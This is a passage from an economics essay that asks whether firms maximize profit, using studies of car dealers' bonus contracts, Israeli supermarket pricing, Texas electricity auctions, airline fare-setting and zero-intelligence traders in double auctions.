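Selection may also have weakened. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that employment at American businesses responds less to their productivity than it did a few decades ago. In the two-firm example, halving the difference in growth rates would roughly double the 239 years.

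## Car dealers and supermarkets that leave profit unclaimed

Economists testing whether a firm maximizes profit usually have to estimate what it would have earned by acting differently. In *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) could calculate this almost exactly for one kind of decision. A large carmaker offered its American dealers a choice between two bonus contracts each year, and the researchers knew each dealer's monthly sales and the rules of both contracts.

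The data cover 4,170 dealers, all independent businesses, from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 2,482 signed up for a contract at least once, for a total of 6,855 dealer-years under contract. In 20 percent of those dealer-years, the dealer would have earned more with the other contract or with no contract. These mistakes cost an average of $18,453 a year.

### Two bonus contracts

The high tier cost $40,000 a year to join and the low tier $20,000. Both paid a bonus for each vehicle, which depended on how the month's sales compared with a goal. The goal was the dealer's own sales in the same month of the previous year. A typical schedule from 2017 looked like this:

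| Sales as a share of the goal | Bonus per vehicle, high tier | Bonus per vehicle, low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 95–100% | $100 | $50 |
| 100–106% | $200 | $150 |
| 106–120% | $500 | $350 |
| Above 120% | $600 | $400 |

Suppose a dealer sold 30 vehicles every month last year. If it does the same this year, it earns $32,000 from the high tier after the fee and $34,000 from the low tier. If it sells 33 a month, it earns $158,000 from the high tier and $118,600 from the low tier.

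Huffman and colleagues calculated what each dealer would have earned under the alternative contracts if its sales had been the same. This should understate the cost of a mistake, because a dealer with a different contract could also have changed its sales to earn more.

Most of the dealers' mistakes came from being too cautious. In 11.9 percent of dealer-years, the dealer was in the low tier and would have done better in the high one. The reverse was true in only 0.9 percent. In another 7.3 percent, the dealer should not have joined at all. If every enrolled dealer had followed the crude rule of taking the high tier every year, the mistake rate would have been about 11 percent instead of 20.

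Dealers responded to the stakes. Those who stood to gain $100,000 or more from the high tier rarely failed to choose it. But about half chose the high tier when the low tier would have been better by almost $20,000. The average loss from mistakes across all enrolled dealers was about $3,700 a year, or 1.4 percent of the average profit from the contract. Selection against a loss of that size would be weak, although the most costly 10 percent of mistakes averaged $58,138.

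### Bad luck or a bad choice

A choice that looks wrong in hindsight may have been sensible when the dealer made it. In the example, the low tier is better by $2,000 if sales stay flat, and the high tier is better by $39,400 if they grow by a tenth. If those are the only two possibilities, the dealer should take the high tier whenever growth is more than about 5 percent likely. If the dealer does so and sales stay flat, Huffman and colleagues' method counts the choice as a mistake, even though it was the better bet.

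They therefore worked out what change in sales a mistaken dealer would have had to expect for its choice to make sense, and how often such changes occur.

| Tier chosen | Profit lost | Change in sales the median dealer had to expect | How often sales changed by more than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $10,000–20,000 | 30% growth | 4.3% of dealer-years |
| Low | $10,000–20,000 | 14% fall | 21.5% |
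| Low | $50,000–60,000 | 27% fall | 4.8% |

A fall of 14 percent is common enough that some dealers in the second row may have had good reason to expect one. The choices of the dealers in the other two rows are harder to justify. A few may have known something that doesn't appear in the sales data, but it is unlikely that so many did.

The contracts for 2018 and 2019 can be used to test dealers' choices without assumptions about forecasts. In those years, the fee and the bonuses in the high tier were exactly double those in the low tier. If the low tier was profitable, the high tier was twice as profitable, and if the low tier lost money, the dealer would have done better not to enroll. The low tier was therefore never the most profitable choice, whatever the dealer's sales. Yet 15.1 percent of enrolled dealers chose it in 2018 and 12.5 percent in 2019.

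Risk aversion could explain some of these choices. Suppose the low tier is equally likely to bring a profit of $30,000 or a loss of $20,000, and the high tier a profit of $60,000 or a loss of $40,000. The high tier earns more on average ($10,000 rather than $5,000), but a family business that could not survive a loss of $40,000 might sensibly choose the low tier, like the bird that has to eat 5 berries to live through the night. An ideal agent model with a different currency would then fit the owner, but the claim that the firm maximizes profit would still be false. Risk aversion doesn't readily explain why dealers with stronger competition made fewer mistakes, since competition presumably gives an owner more reason to fear a loss.

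### What competition changes

Huffman and colleagues measured competition by local market concentration, using measures such as the largest rival's share of sales. In the most competitive quarter of dealer-years, the mistake rate was still 17 percent, and the average loss was $18,231, almost the same as in the whole sample. Their model implies a mistake rate of 16 percent under perfect competition and 34 percent under monopoly.

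These two figures are extrapolations, since the largest rival has about a fifth of sales in the average market. They also depend on how one measures concentration. Across the study's eight main regressions, the implied rate ranges from 6 to 18 percent under perfect competition and from 28 to 34 percent under monopoly. The 6 percent figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that competition reduces mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many would remain under perfect competition.

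Markets with few competitors may differ in other ways too. For example, they may have more small dealers, which make more of these mistakes. Four of the regressions avoid this problem by comparing each dealer with itself as rivals open, close, merge or grow. Their estimated effects are about as large or larger, but only two are significant at the usual 5 percent level. Huffman and colleagues also checked whether sales are simply easier to predict in competitive markets. They found mixed results when they compared markets, but no relationship when they compared each dealer with itself.

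They think inattention is the most likely cause of the mistakes, and that competition is a "wake-up call" that leads managers to forecast more carefully. Their data cannot confirm this. Some managers may be too pessimistic about sales, and others may join the high tier because they think the manufacturer expects it.

### When Israel banned prices ending in 99

The car dealers faced a new calculation every year, but supermarkets had long used prices ending in 99. Such prices exploit left-digit bias, shoppers' tendency to focus too much on the first digit. In *More than a Penny's Worth* (2023), Avner Strulov-Shlain estimated that American shoppers respond to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents.

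Israel abolished its 1-agora coin in 1991 and its 5-agorot coin in 2008 (100 agorot make a shekel). From January 1, 2014, it also banned prices that needed those coins, so a shop that had charged 4.99 shekels had to choose a price such as 4.90 or 5.00. Strulov-Shlain used the ban to test whether supermarkets understood why their old prices worked, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025) summarizes his results.

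Before the ban, about 45 percent of supermarket prices ended in 99 and almost none in 00. If the shops had understood left-digit bias, they would have switched to prices ending in 90. After the ban, about 40 percent of prices ended in 90, but 20 percent ended in 00. Charging 5.00 instead of 4.90 reduced demand by 5 to 9 percent, although the price was only 2 percent higher.

The loss of profit was smaller, because the shop earns 10 agorot more on each sale. Suppose an item costs the shop 3 shekels and it sells 100 of them at 4.90, for a profit of 190. At 5.00 it sells 91 to 95 and makes 182 to 190, so it loses at most about 4 percent. If the item costs the shop 4 shekels, the round price earns slightly more, so some prices of 5.00 may not have been mistakes. Overall, Strulov-Shlain estimates from a model that mispricing right after the reform reduced profit by about 0.75 percentage points.

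The shops recovered this loss within a year. By then the share of prices ending in 00 had fallen to between 5 and 8 percent, and by 2018–2019 it was about 3 percent. Chicago Booth Review's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* (2026) reports that endings in 90 had reached 65 percent. This was well above the old share of prices ending in 99, so the shops had probably been setting too few prices just below a round number before the ban. Strulov-Shlain estimates that their pricing ended up closer to the optimum than before.

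He concludes that the shops had been following simple rules without knowing why they worked. "End the price in 99" is a good rule of thumb while such prices are legal, but it doesn't help shops choose a price once they aren't. The supermarkets mostly corrected their error in a year because managers could see their sales fall and change the price, whereas the fig wasp *C. arabicus* still lays too many sons when it shares a fig with another species.

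### One price in every store

A third case of unclaimed profit is harder to judge. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers' incomes and competition vary widely between locations. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit by not setting the most profitable price in each store.

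The best price depends on how strongly shoppers react to it. If a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by *e* percent, and each unit costs the store *c*, the most profitable price is

*p*\* = *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1)

For an item that costs $2, the best price is $3.33 where *e* is 2.5 and $3.00 where *e* is 3. Suppose a chain has one store of each kind, charges $3.15 in both, and sells equal amounts in each at that price. It loses only about 0.65 percent of its gross profit on the item, even though the two best prices differ by 11 percent. As with the ship's speed, small departures from the optimum make little difference. For a large chain, though, even a small percentage can be millions of dollars, which would pay for a lot of pricing research.

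People in the industry often told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains charge uniform prices because of managerial inertia or concern that varying prices would damage the brand. Economic theorists have also shown that uniform prices can soften competition between chains. Of these explanations, only inertia is clearly a failure to maximize profit. If customers who discover a higher price at their own store stop shopping there, the $16 million estimate leaves out a cost of varying prices.

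Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, challenged the idea that chains pass up a large profit. They estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that, within a local market, shoppers respond to price much more similarly at stores of the same chain than at stores of different chains. A chain also cannot easily use its own data to distinguish statistically between its stores' price responses. If so, it has little to gain from tailoring prices and couldn't reliably work out which stores should charge more, so uniform pricing could be close to optimal given the chain's information.

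This is a strong objection to calling uniform prices a plain mistake, but a chain could get better information by deliberately varying its prices. Strulov-Shlain similarly blames the Israeli shops' ignorance on too little experimentation. It is unclear whether such experiments would pay for themselves.

Chains do vary prices when the reason is easy to observe. Butters, Sacks and Seo (2022), in *How Do National Firms Respond to Local Cost Shocks?*, studied 35,151 stores in 96 chains that operate in several states. When a local tax or other cost changed, the chains changed prices only in the affected stores, so they are able and willing to charge different prices in different places. This fits the explanation that chains lack information, because a chain knows how much a tax has risen but has to estimate how much more a rich neighborhood would pay. It also fits the concern about the brand,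 since shoppers may resent a price rise less if a tax caused it.

An economist who assumed profit maximization would thus predict the chains' response to local taxes fairly well but their response to local demand badly. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that price uniformity also varies across products, even within categories of food.

### Learning, imitation and exit

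Friedman's argument relied on firms losing resources when they fail to maximize profit, but the firms in these studies can also improve without any of them closing. Huffman and colleagues tried to separate these two effects among car dealers by removing the 461 dealers that left during the three years and repeating the analysis. The estimated effect of competition hardly changed; in one regression, the gap between monopoly and perfect competition went from 17.6 to 18.4 percentage points. Dealers in competitive markets were also no more likely to leave. Competition therefore seems to have reduced mistakes mainly by improving the choices of dealers that stayed in business.

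Bad choosers still appear to have been less likely to survive. The published estimates imply that dealers who left had made mistakes in roughly 40 percent of their years under contract, about twice the rate of the others. Some of that difference probably arose because failing dealers have falling sales, which make almost any contract look bad in hindsight. The dealers who left also account for less than 6 percent of the dealer-years, so leaving them out lowers the overall mistake rate by only about one percentage point. Three years is a short time for selection to act, so exit may matter more over decades.

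Entry has the opposite effect, because dealers that opened during the study made mistakes 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for established ones. Either new dealers learn, or the worst of them close before they become established.

There is some direct evidence of learning. Among dealers that stayed enrolled from one year to the next, more than a third of those in the low tier moved to the high tier, while 1 to 2 percent moved down. Some of these dealers were responding to the new contracts of 2018, but the share wrongly in the low tier also fell between 2018 and 2019, when the rules were much the same. In the concrete industry, the economist Matthew Backus likewise traced the effect of competition on productivity to changes within firms rather than to selection among them.

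Learning and selection are also hard to tell apart among individual traders. In 2003, the economist John List reported a test of the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it. He gave people at a sports card show one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors. The dealers may have lost the effect through trading, or people who hate parting with their cards may never become dealers.

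To separate these explanations, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, arranged for people to gain trading experience instead of letting them choose whether to get it. He found that experience alone can eliminate the anomaly. Experience does not eliminate every anomaly, however. Huffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional financial traders were still too averse to short-term losses.

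In Israel, learning is the only plausible explanation for such a fast recovery, because a year of slightly lower profits is unlikely to have closed many supermarkets. Some chains switched abruptly from prices ending in 00 to prices ending in 90, as if a manager had suddenly understood the problem, while others adjusted product by product. A chain that switched abruptly may have worked this out from its own sales or copied a competitor, and we can't tell which from prices alone.

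*Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity* (2022) reports that Israeli supermarkets adopted prices ending in 9 on a large scale between 2003 and 2005. Imitation should have been easy, since anyone can walk into a rival's shop and read the prices. Yet 0 remained the most common ending in convenience stores, which had at least ten years to follow the supermarkets before the ban. Convenience store managers may have missed the advantage of 9-endings, or the advantage may be smaller there, since someone buying a cold drink has little reason to compare prices.

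Imitation can also preserve a mistake. If nearly every chain charges the same price in all its stores, a manager who looks to competitors for guidance will find no example of a chain that makes more profit by varying its prices.

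## Electricity auctions and airline tickets

The car dealers chose between two contracts once a year. Power companies and airlines set prices every hour or every day, and the best price depends on what rivals offer or how many customers will come later. Researchers could still calculate the best prices in one electricity market and one airline market, because they had unusually detailed data on costs and on how the firms made decisions.

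### How a generator should bid

Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Power companies sell most of their output under private contracts and tell the grid operator a day ahead how much they will produce. Demand never matches these plans exactly, so the operator also runs an hourly auction, which handles 2 to 5 percent of the state's power. Each company submits a bid curve that lists how much more or less than planned it will produce at each price. The operator finds the price at which the bids add up to what it needs, and everyone trades at that price.

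A company's best bid depends on its costs, its contracts and its rivals' bids. Let *S* be the amount it supplies in the auction, C(*S*) the cost of producing it and *Q* the amount it still owes customers under its contracts. Its residual demand, R(*p*), is total demand minus what rivals offer at price *p*. The auction price affects its income only on the difference between *S* and *Q*, because it has already sold *Q* at a fixed price. Apart from that fixed income, its profit is

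*p*(*S* − *Q*) − C(*S*), where *S* = R(*p*)

Setting the slope of profit with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p* − C′(*S*) = (*S* − *Q*) / (−R′(*p*))

The left side is the markup over marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The right side is the company's net sales divided by the sales it would lose if the price rose by a dollar.

Suppose a company's marginal cost is $25, it could sell 400 units at that price, and each $1 increase in price reduces its sales by 50 units. If it owes 100 units, its best price is $28, at which it sells 250. If it owes 500 units, it is a net buyer and wants a low price, so it should bid $24, a dollar below its marginal cost.

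A hot evening raises residual demand, which changes the price and quantity the formula gives. If changes in the weather and in rivals' contracts only shift residual demand sideways, these price and quantity pairs form a single bid curve that is best for every such shift. The company then doesn't need to forecast total demand, and its attitude to risk doesn't affect its bids.

### Who captured the profit

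Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared this ideal curve with the bids of 35 companies on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. They knew each plant's fuel costs. The contracts were secret, but a company whose sales exactly match its contracts has no reason to bid above or below its marginal cost. Hortaçsu and Puller therefore took *Q* to be the quantity at which a company's bid curve crossed its cost curve.

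They scored each company from 0 percent, for staying out of the auction, to 100 percent, for the best possible bids. The table shows six of the companies.

| Company | Available profit per hour | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |

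Of the 35 companies, 22 captured less than 20 percent, and two did worse than if they had stayed out. The usual error was a bid curve that was much too steep. In one auction, Guadalupe effectively refused to trade. It could raise or lower its output at a marginal cost of $28, but it offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and no reduction until the price fell to $11.

Most companies could have bid better with the information they had. The grid operator published the combined bids of all companies after two days, so a company could work out what its rivals had offered three days earlier and bid as if they would repeat those offers. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that this simple rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bids. Only Reliant already did about as well as the rule.

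The steep bids also wasted fuel, because when a company prices its cheap plant out of the auction, a more expensive one has to run. In the 62 auctions with complete cost data, production cost 27 percent more than necessary. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute only about a fifth of this waste to skilled bidders using their market power, and the rest to companies that hardly took part. An economist who assumed that every company maximized profit would have attributed all of it to market power.

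### Scale, skill and thinking about rivals

Companies with more at stake generally bid better, although size alone explained only 15 percent of the variation in performance. Central Power and Light had plenty to gain but captured very little of it, while the small City of Bryan did fairly well. Publicly owned utilities performed about as well as investor-owned ones of similar size.

One market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. They argue that poor bidding could be sensible for a small company. This is surely true of the city of Denton's utility, which could have gained only $31 an hour by bidding better. The argument is less convincing for Guadalupe, which gave up about $2,240 in the average hour studied. At that rate, about 450 hours a year, or fewer than two each weekday, would cover the desk's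 running costs. Guadalupe could also have paid a specialist firm to bid for it.

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, proposed that companies differ in how deeply they think about their rivals. In their model, a level-0 company offers exactly what it owes under its contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and chooses the best bid against them. A level-2 company expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A company that expects its rivals to offer little power thinks it can raise the price without losing many sales, so its bid curve is too steep. Higher-level companies expect more competition, so their bid curves are flatter.

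They fitted this model to the bids of 12 companies in 99 auctions. The smallest company had about a 50 percent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 percent chance of being at level 1, while the largest bid much as the standard theory predicts. Size was the strongest predictor of a company's level, but its estimated effect shrank by almost four fifths once the model included whether the trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance. Large companies may therefore bid better partly because they can hire trained traders. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers had to identify many of the staff from sources such as LinkedIn.

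The best evidence for the model comes from a two-month shutdown of a nuclear generator in late 2002. Without its output, each company's rivals would have to use more expensive plants, so the company would lose fewer sales by raising its price. The three largest companies responded with steeper bids, as they should have. The three smallest did not, although they did respond to changes in their own costs. When fitted to data from outside the shutdown, the model explained 56 percent of the variation in profits during the shutdown, compared with 25 percent for a model in which every company bids optimally against its rivals' actual bids.

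The economist Ariel Pakes (2017), commenting on a draft, pointed out that the study had little earlier work to rely on and had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested. One was the level-0 behavior, which the researchers chose partly because it resembled the bids they saw. The shutdown supports the broader claim that small companies ignored their rivals, but not the exact hierarchy of levels.

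The differences in skill affect which policies would reduce waste. In the paper's simulations, raising the six smallest companies to the skill level of the median company cut production costs by 7 percent when the grid needed extra power and by 18 percent when it needed less. If the largest company took over the smallest one's bidding, costs fell by 3 to 6 percent, even though the market became more concentrated. If it took over the median company's bidding, costs rose by 10 percent, because the added market power outweighed the gain in skill. A model in which every company already bids perfectly would not predict the savings from merging the largest and smallest companies.

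Neither learning nor selection corrected the errors quickly. Hortaçsu and Puller found that companies' scores rose by about 10 percentage points a year, and the later study found almost no learning in the market's second year. Only one of the companies in that study had changed hands by 2005. Unlike the Israeli supermarkets, which could see their sales fall, a power company that prices itself out of an auction sees only that it sold nothing. Several companies told the researchers that they lacked the staff to check how well they had bid. The auction was also a small part of their business, so a company could bid badly and still do well overall.

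### Who sets an air fare

Even a large airline with trained staff can set prices far from those a single maximizer would set. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied an American airline that, on condition of anonymity, gave them its sales records, its forecasts and the code of its pricing system. The figures below come from the January 2023 version of the paper, which covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes.

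No single person or department at the airline decides what a ticket costs. The network planning department chooses the routes and the size of the planes. The pricing department draws up a menu of fares for each route, with conditions such as buying 14 days ahead. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will buy at each price. An algorithm then uses the menu, the forecast and the number of empty seats to calculate how many seats to sell at each fare.

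The algorithm builds on an idea from the 1970s. Suppose a traveler offers $150 for a seat today, and someone might pay $400 for it later. The airline should accept the $150 if the chance of filling the seat at $400 is below 150/400, or 37.5 percent. A higher demand forecast raises that chance, so the algorithm makes fewer seats available at the low fare.

To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm treats all future demand as if it would arrive at once, even though it will revise its decision the next day. It also prices each flight separately, without accounting for competitors' fares or for travelers who will switch to the airline's 11 o'clock flight if the 9 o'clock flight is expensive. These simplifications tend to make it undervalue empty seats and sell them too cheaply.

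The fare menus make this worse. A fare is certainly too low if a higher one would bring in more money. For example, if 100 people buy at $100 and 95 would buy at $110, the higher fare brings in $450 more and leaves five seats to sell. By the revenue management department's own estimates, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in this sense in 98 percent of cases. When a flight has plenty of empty seats, the algorithm offers the lowest fare on the menu, even if a higher one would earn more.

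The revenue management department cannot change the menu or the algorithm, but it can change the forecasts. Its analysts deliberately inflate them, predicting on average 15 percent more sales than actually occur. The algorithm then holds back more seats and charges more. By the department's estimates, fares are too low on 38 percent of flights with the inflated forecasts, compared with 98 percent without the inflation.

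### Why neither department fixes it alone

When Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues simulated deleting the fares that are too low, revenue fell by 5 percent. The pricing department would use the inflated forecasts to decide which fares to delete, so it would delete too many. Revenue would also fall if the revenue management department made its forecasts more accurate and the menus stayed the same. Inflating the forecasts by another 50 percent or more would raise revenue by less than 1 percent.

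A made-up example shows how two departments with the same goal can get stuck. The numbers are the airline's revenue.

| | Inflated forecasts | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fares on the menu | 100 | 97 |
| No cheap fares | 95 | 105 |

If revenue starts at 100, either department lowers it by changing alone, but the two could raise it to 105 by changing together. The researchers say that the departments, unlike the queen and workers in an ant colony, have no conflict of interest, and they found no sign of one in the measures the airline uses to judge performance. Each department controls only part of the decision and takes the rest as given.

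It is less certain that the real airline is stuck in this way. The researchers tested one change to the menus and a range of forecast adjustments, so they have not ruled out that some other change by a single department would be profitable. In a 2022 abstract, they concluded that the teams did not make the best allowance for each other's biases, but later versions of the paper treat the teams' inputs as best replies to each other. The researchers also could not calculate the best combination of menus and forecasts, because there are too many possibilities.

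They could, however, calculate what a single maximizer would charge on routes with no more than two flights a day. This imaginary airline knows what travelers will pay, takes into account that they can switch between its flights, and plans for the fact that it will change its prices later. Compared with the real one, it would change

- its revenue by +14 percent;
- the benefit to leisure travelers, beyond what they pay, by +8 percent;
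- the benefit to business travelers by −23 percent;
- the total benefit to travelers and the airline by −6 percent.

Leisure travelers would gain if the airline priced as a single maximizer, because they tend to book early, when the inflated forecasts keep fares too high. Business travelers book late, and the single maximizer would charge them much more. The airline's failure to act as one agent therefore costs it money but makes its passengers and owners, taken together, better off.

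The 14 percent includes more than the value of coordination, because the single maximizer also has a better algorithm and a better model of demand. It also knows demand exactly, whereas a real airline would have to estimate it.

Wrongly assuming that an airline acts as a single maximizer can also mislead economists about its customers. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues estimated from searches and bookings that a 1 percent rise in fares reduces sales by about 1 percent. When they instead assumed that the airline's prices were optimal, they estimated a fall of about 4 percent from the same data. The assumption raises the estimate because a single maximizer would set fares this low only if travelers were very sensitive to price.

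A model of two departments fits the airline better than a model of one firm. Apart from the fit, the researchers had evidence for modeling the departments separately, because they had records of which department controlled what and could read the code that combined the decisions.

### Whether the arrangement is the best available

A defender of profit maximization can reply that coordination is expensive. Choosing fares and seat allocations together involves more than 10^1000 possible combinations even on the smallest flights, and airlines sell through shared booking systems that limit how many fares they can offer. If merging the departments and replacing the algorithm would cost more than 14 percent of revenue, the current arrangement could be the best available. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on these costs.

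That inference assumes that the airline has made the best choice. If any unclaimed profit counts as proof of a hidden cost, no amount of unclaimed profit could count against maximization. The example of the bird and its two bushes has the same problem. Hidden costs need separate evidence. In the Texas case, the researchers had an estimate of what a trading desk costs, and several companies seem to have been giving up more profit than that.

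If airlines adopted the simple algorithm because computing was expensive, they should have replaced it with better ones as computers became cheaper. The airline's code has hardly changed in 25 years, which suggests inertia, although the full problem is still too large to solve exactly. Comparing airlines is of limited use because job advertisements show that all the major carriers, including recently founded ones, separate pricing from revenue management. A new airline with few routes should find coordination easier, so the separation there looks more like imitation than a considered choice, unless the shared booking systems leave it little alternative.

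An experiment would be more decisive. An airline could give one team control of both the menus and the forecasts on randomly chosen routes for a year, let it change the algorithm, and record the cost of staff, software and computing separately from the change in revenue. If coordination costs justify the present arrangement, the extra revenue on those routes should not cover the extra cost.

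## Markets made of simple or mistaken traders

A market can match the predictions for ideal agents even if its traders choose at random, so a model can be right about the market as a whole but wrong about the traders. By contrast, an economist who assumes that an airline sets prices as a single maximizer will misjudge the airline's customers, because the assumption is wrong about the firm as a whole.

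### Shoppers who choose at random

Economists usually explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises by assuming that shoppers maximize utility. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that this assumption is unnecessary. His result, as described in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023), is that total purchases still fall if consumers choose at random among the combinations of goods they can afford. A higher price makes some combinations that contain a lot of the good unaffordable.

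Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have $12 to spend on oranges and apples, and both cost $1. Each shopper buys a random number of oranges from 0 to 12, all equally likely, and spends the rest of the money on apples. Together they buy about 6,000 oranges. If the price of an orange rises to $2 and the shoppers choose at random again, each can afford at most 6, and the total falls to about 3,000, even though roughly 23 percent of the shoppers buy more oranges than before.

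An ideal shopper who maximized the number of oranges times the number of apples would also go from 6 oranges to 3. The ideal agent model would therefore correctly predict the direction and size of the change in the totals, although no shopper was maximizing anything.

### Programs that bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested random choice in a continuous double auction, which resembles trading on a stock exchange. Buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time. When a bid equals or exceeds an asking price, the buyer and seller trade at whichever price came first.

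The experimenters told each buyer what a unit was worth to her and each seller what it would cost him, and nobody knew anyone else's figures. If a buyer who values a unit at 120 buys it for 80 from a seller with a cost of 50, she gains 40 and he gains 30. Standard theory predicts that people will trade at the price where buyers want as many units as sellers offer. If everyone trades at that price, the total gain is as large as possible.

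Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of program. The first picked prices up to 200 at random. The second also picked at random but could not trade at a loss, so buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than their cost. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) reports that the students and the programs that could not trade at a loss both captured close to 99 percent of the possible gains. The unrestricted programs captured 90 percent or less.

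Sunder recalls that he and Gode wrote the random program because his students wanted their own trading programs to compete against one of his. The result surprised the two so much that they spent months looking for errors in their software.

### How an auction sorts random bidders

Part of the explanation is the rule that the highest bid wins. Suppose a seller has one unit, which one buyer values at 100 and a rival values at less. If the rival gets it, the market loses the difference between their values. The table compares a lottery between the two buyers with an auction in which each bids at random between zero and her own value.

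| Rival's value | Loss if the rival wins | Rival's chance of winning the auction | Average loss, lottery | Average loss, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 5% | 45 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 25% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 45% | 5 | 4.5 |

A rival who values the unit very little can rarely outbid the first buyer, and although a rival who values it nearly as much as the first buyer often can, little is lost when that happens. Even with very many identical rivals, the average loss never exceeds 25, so the auction captures at least 75 percent of the possible gain. Sunder reports that this minimum rises to 81 percent if sellers also name prices, because an inefficient trade then requires two chance events instead of one.

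Repeated bidding also matters. If a buyer values a unit at 100, it costs the seller nothing, and each names a random price between 0 and 100, the bid will meet the asking price only half the time. A single round would lose half the possible gains on average, but traders who can keep trying will eventually trade. This may be one reason bad bids were so wasteful in Texas, where a company that priced itself out of an hourly auction could not bid again for that hour.

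Gode and Sunder credited the high efficiency mainly to the market's structure, in which they included the ban on losses. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no organizer could enforce such a ban without knowing what the good was worth to every buyer. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a mild form of rationality in the traders. The experiment supports this objection, because both kinds of program traded under the same auction rules and differed only in the ban. But refusing losses is much easier than maximizing profit, so an efficient market is still poor evidence that its traders maximize profit.

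### Where random traders get the price wrong

Prices show the difference between the programs and human traders better than efficiency does. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes a market with a predicted price of 80. The no-loss programs' prices moved closer to 80 during each trading period, but the programs have no memory, so their prices scattered again when a new period began. Human traders' prices settled and stayed settled. Gjerstad and Shachat measured the scatter as a median standard deviation of 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people.

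In 1997, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories showed that even the average price in a market of random traders is close to the predicted price only under certain conditions. Random traders can trade only where bids and asking prices overlap. Cliff (2008) explains in *Market-Based Systems* that their average price is near the predicted price if the likely prices lie symmetrically around the prediction, but can be far off otherwise.

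For example, suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. Theory predicts a price of 50, because sellers left without a buyer will undercut the others. But random sellers ask between 50 and 200 and random buyers bid between 0 and 100, so every trade happens between 50 and 100 and the average price has to be above 50. (If a single random bid and a single random asking price cross, the average is 75.) Given enough time, all five buyers will still get a unit, so the traders make every possible gain even though the price is well above the prediction.

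Cliff and Bruten wrote programs that adjust their profit margins with a simple learning rule. A seller raises its price when a unit sells for more than it was asking, and lowers it when it is losing sales to others. These programs reached the predicted price in markets where random traders had failed, and four years later they outperformed human traders in an experiment at IBM. The price prediction therefore depends on how traders behave, but a simple rule is enough for it to hold.

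### Betting on a coin

Selection might also make a market's prices accurate, by taking money from traders who forecast badly. Alvaro Sandroni published a proof of this in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it in 2006. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the conditions:

- markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every event that affects them;
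- all traders are equally patient;
- the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits;
- at least one trader has accurate beliefs.

Traders with accurate beliefs then hold all the wealth in the long run, and prices reflect their beliefs, regardless of how much each trader dislikes risk.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. One trader knows this, while the other, an optimist, believes it lands heads 80 percent of the time. Each starts with $100. Before every flip, they bet all their money, and afterwards they split the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up. A trader whose utility is the logarithm of wealth does best to divide their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. So on the first flip, the accurate trader bets $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and the optimist bets $80 on heads and $20 on tails.

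If the coin lands heads, the optimist gets 80/140 of the $200, or about $114, and the accurate trader gets $86. If it lands tails, the optimist gets $67 and the accurate trader $133. Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the optimist's by 60/80, and each tail multiplies it by 40/20. After ten flips with six heads, the ratio is (3/4)⁶ × 2⁴ ≈ 2.85. The table continues with six heads in every ten flips. The last column gives the share of the pool bet on heads, which is the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads.

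| Flips | Accurate trader's share of wealth | Price of a heads ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70 cents |
| 10 | 74% | 65 cents |
| 20 | 89% | 62 cents |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60 cents |

The optimist gains on six flips out of ten but still loses nearly all of its wealth. Because each flip moves a large part of the traders' wealth, selection works much faster here than between the two firms, where it took 239 years.

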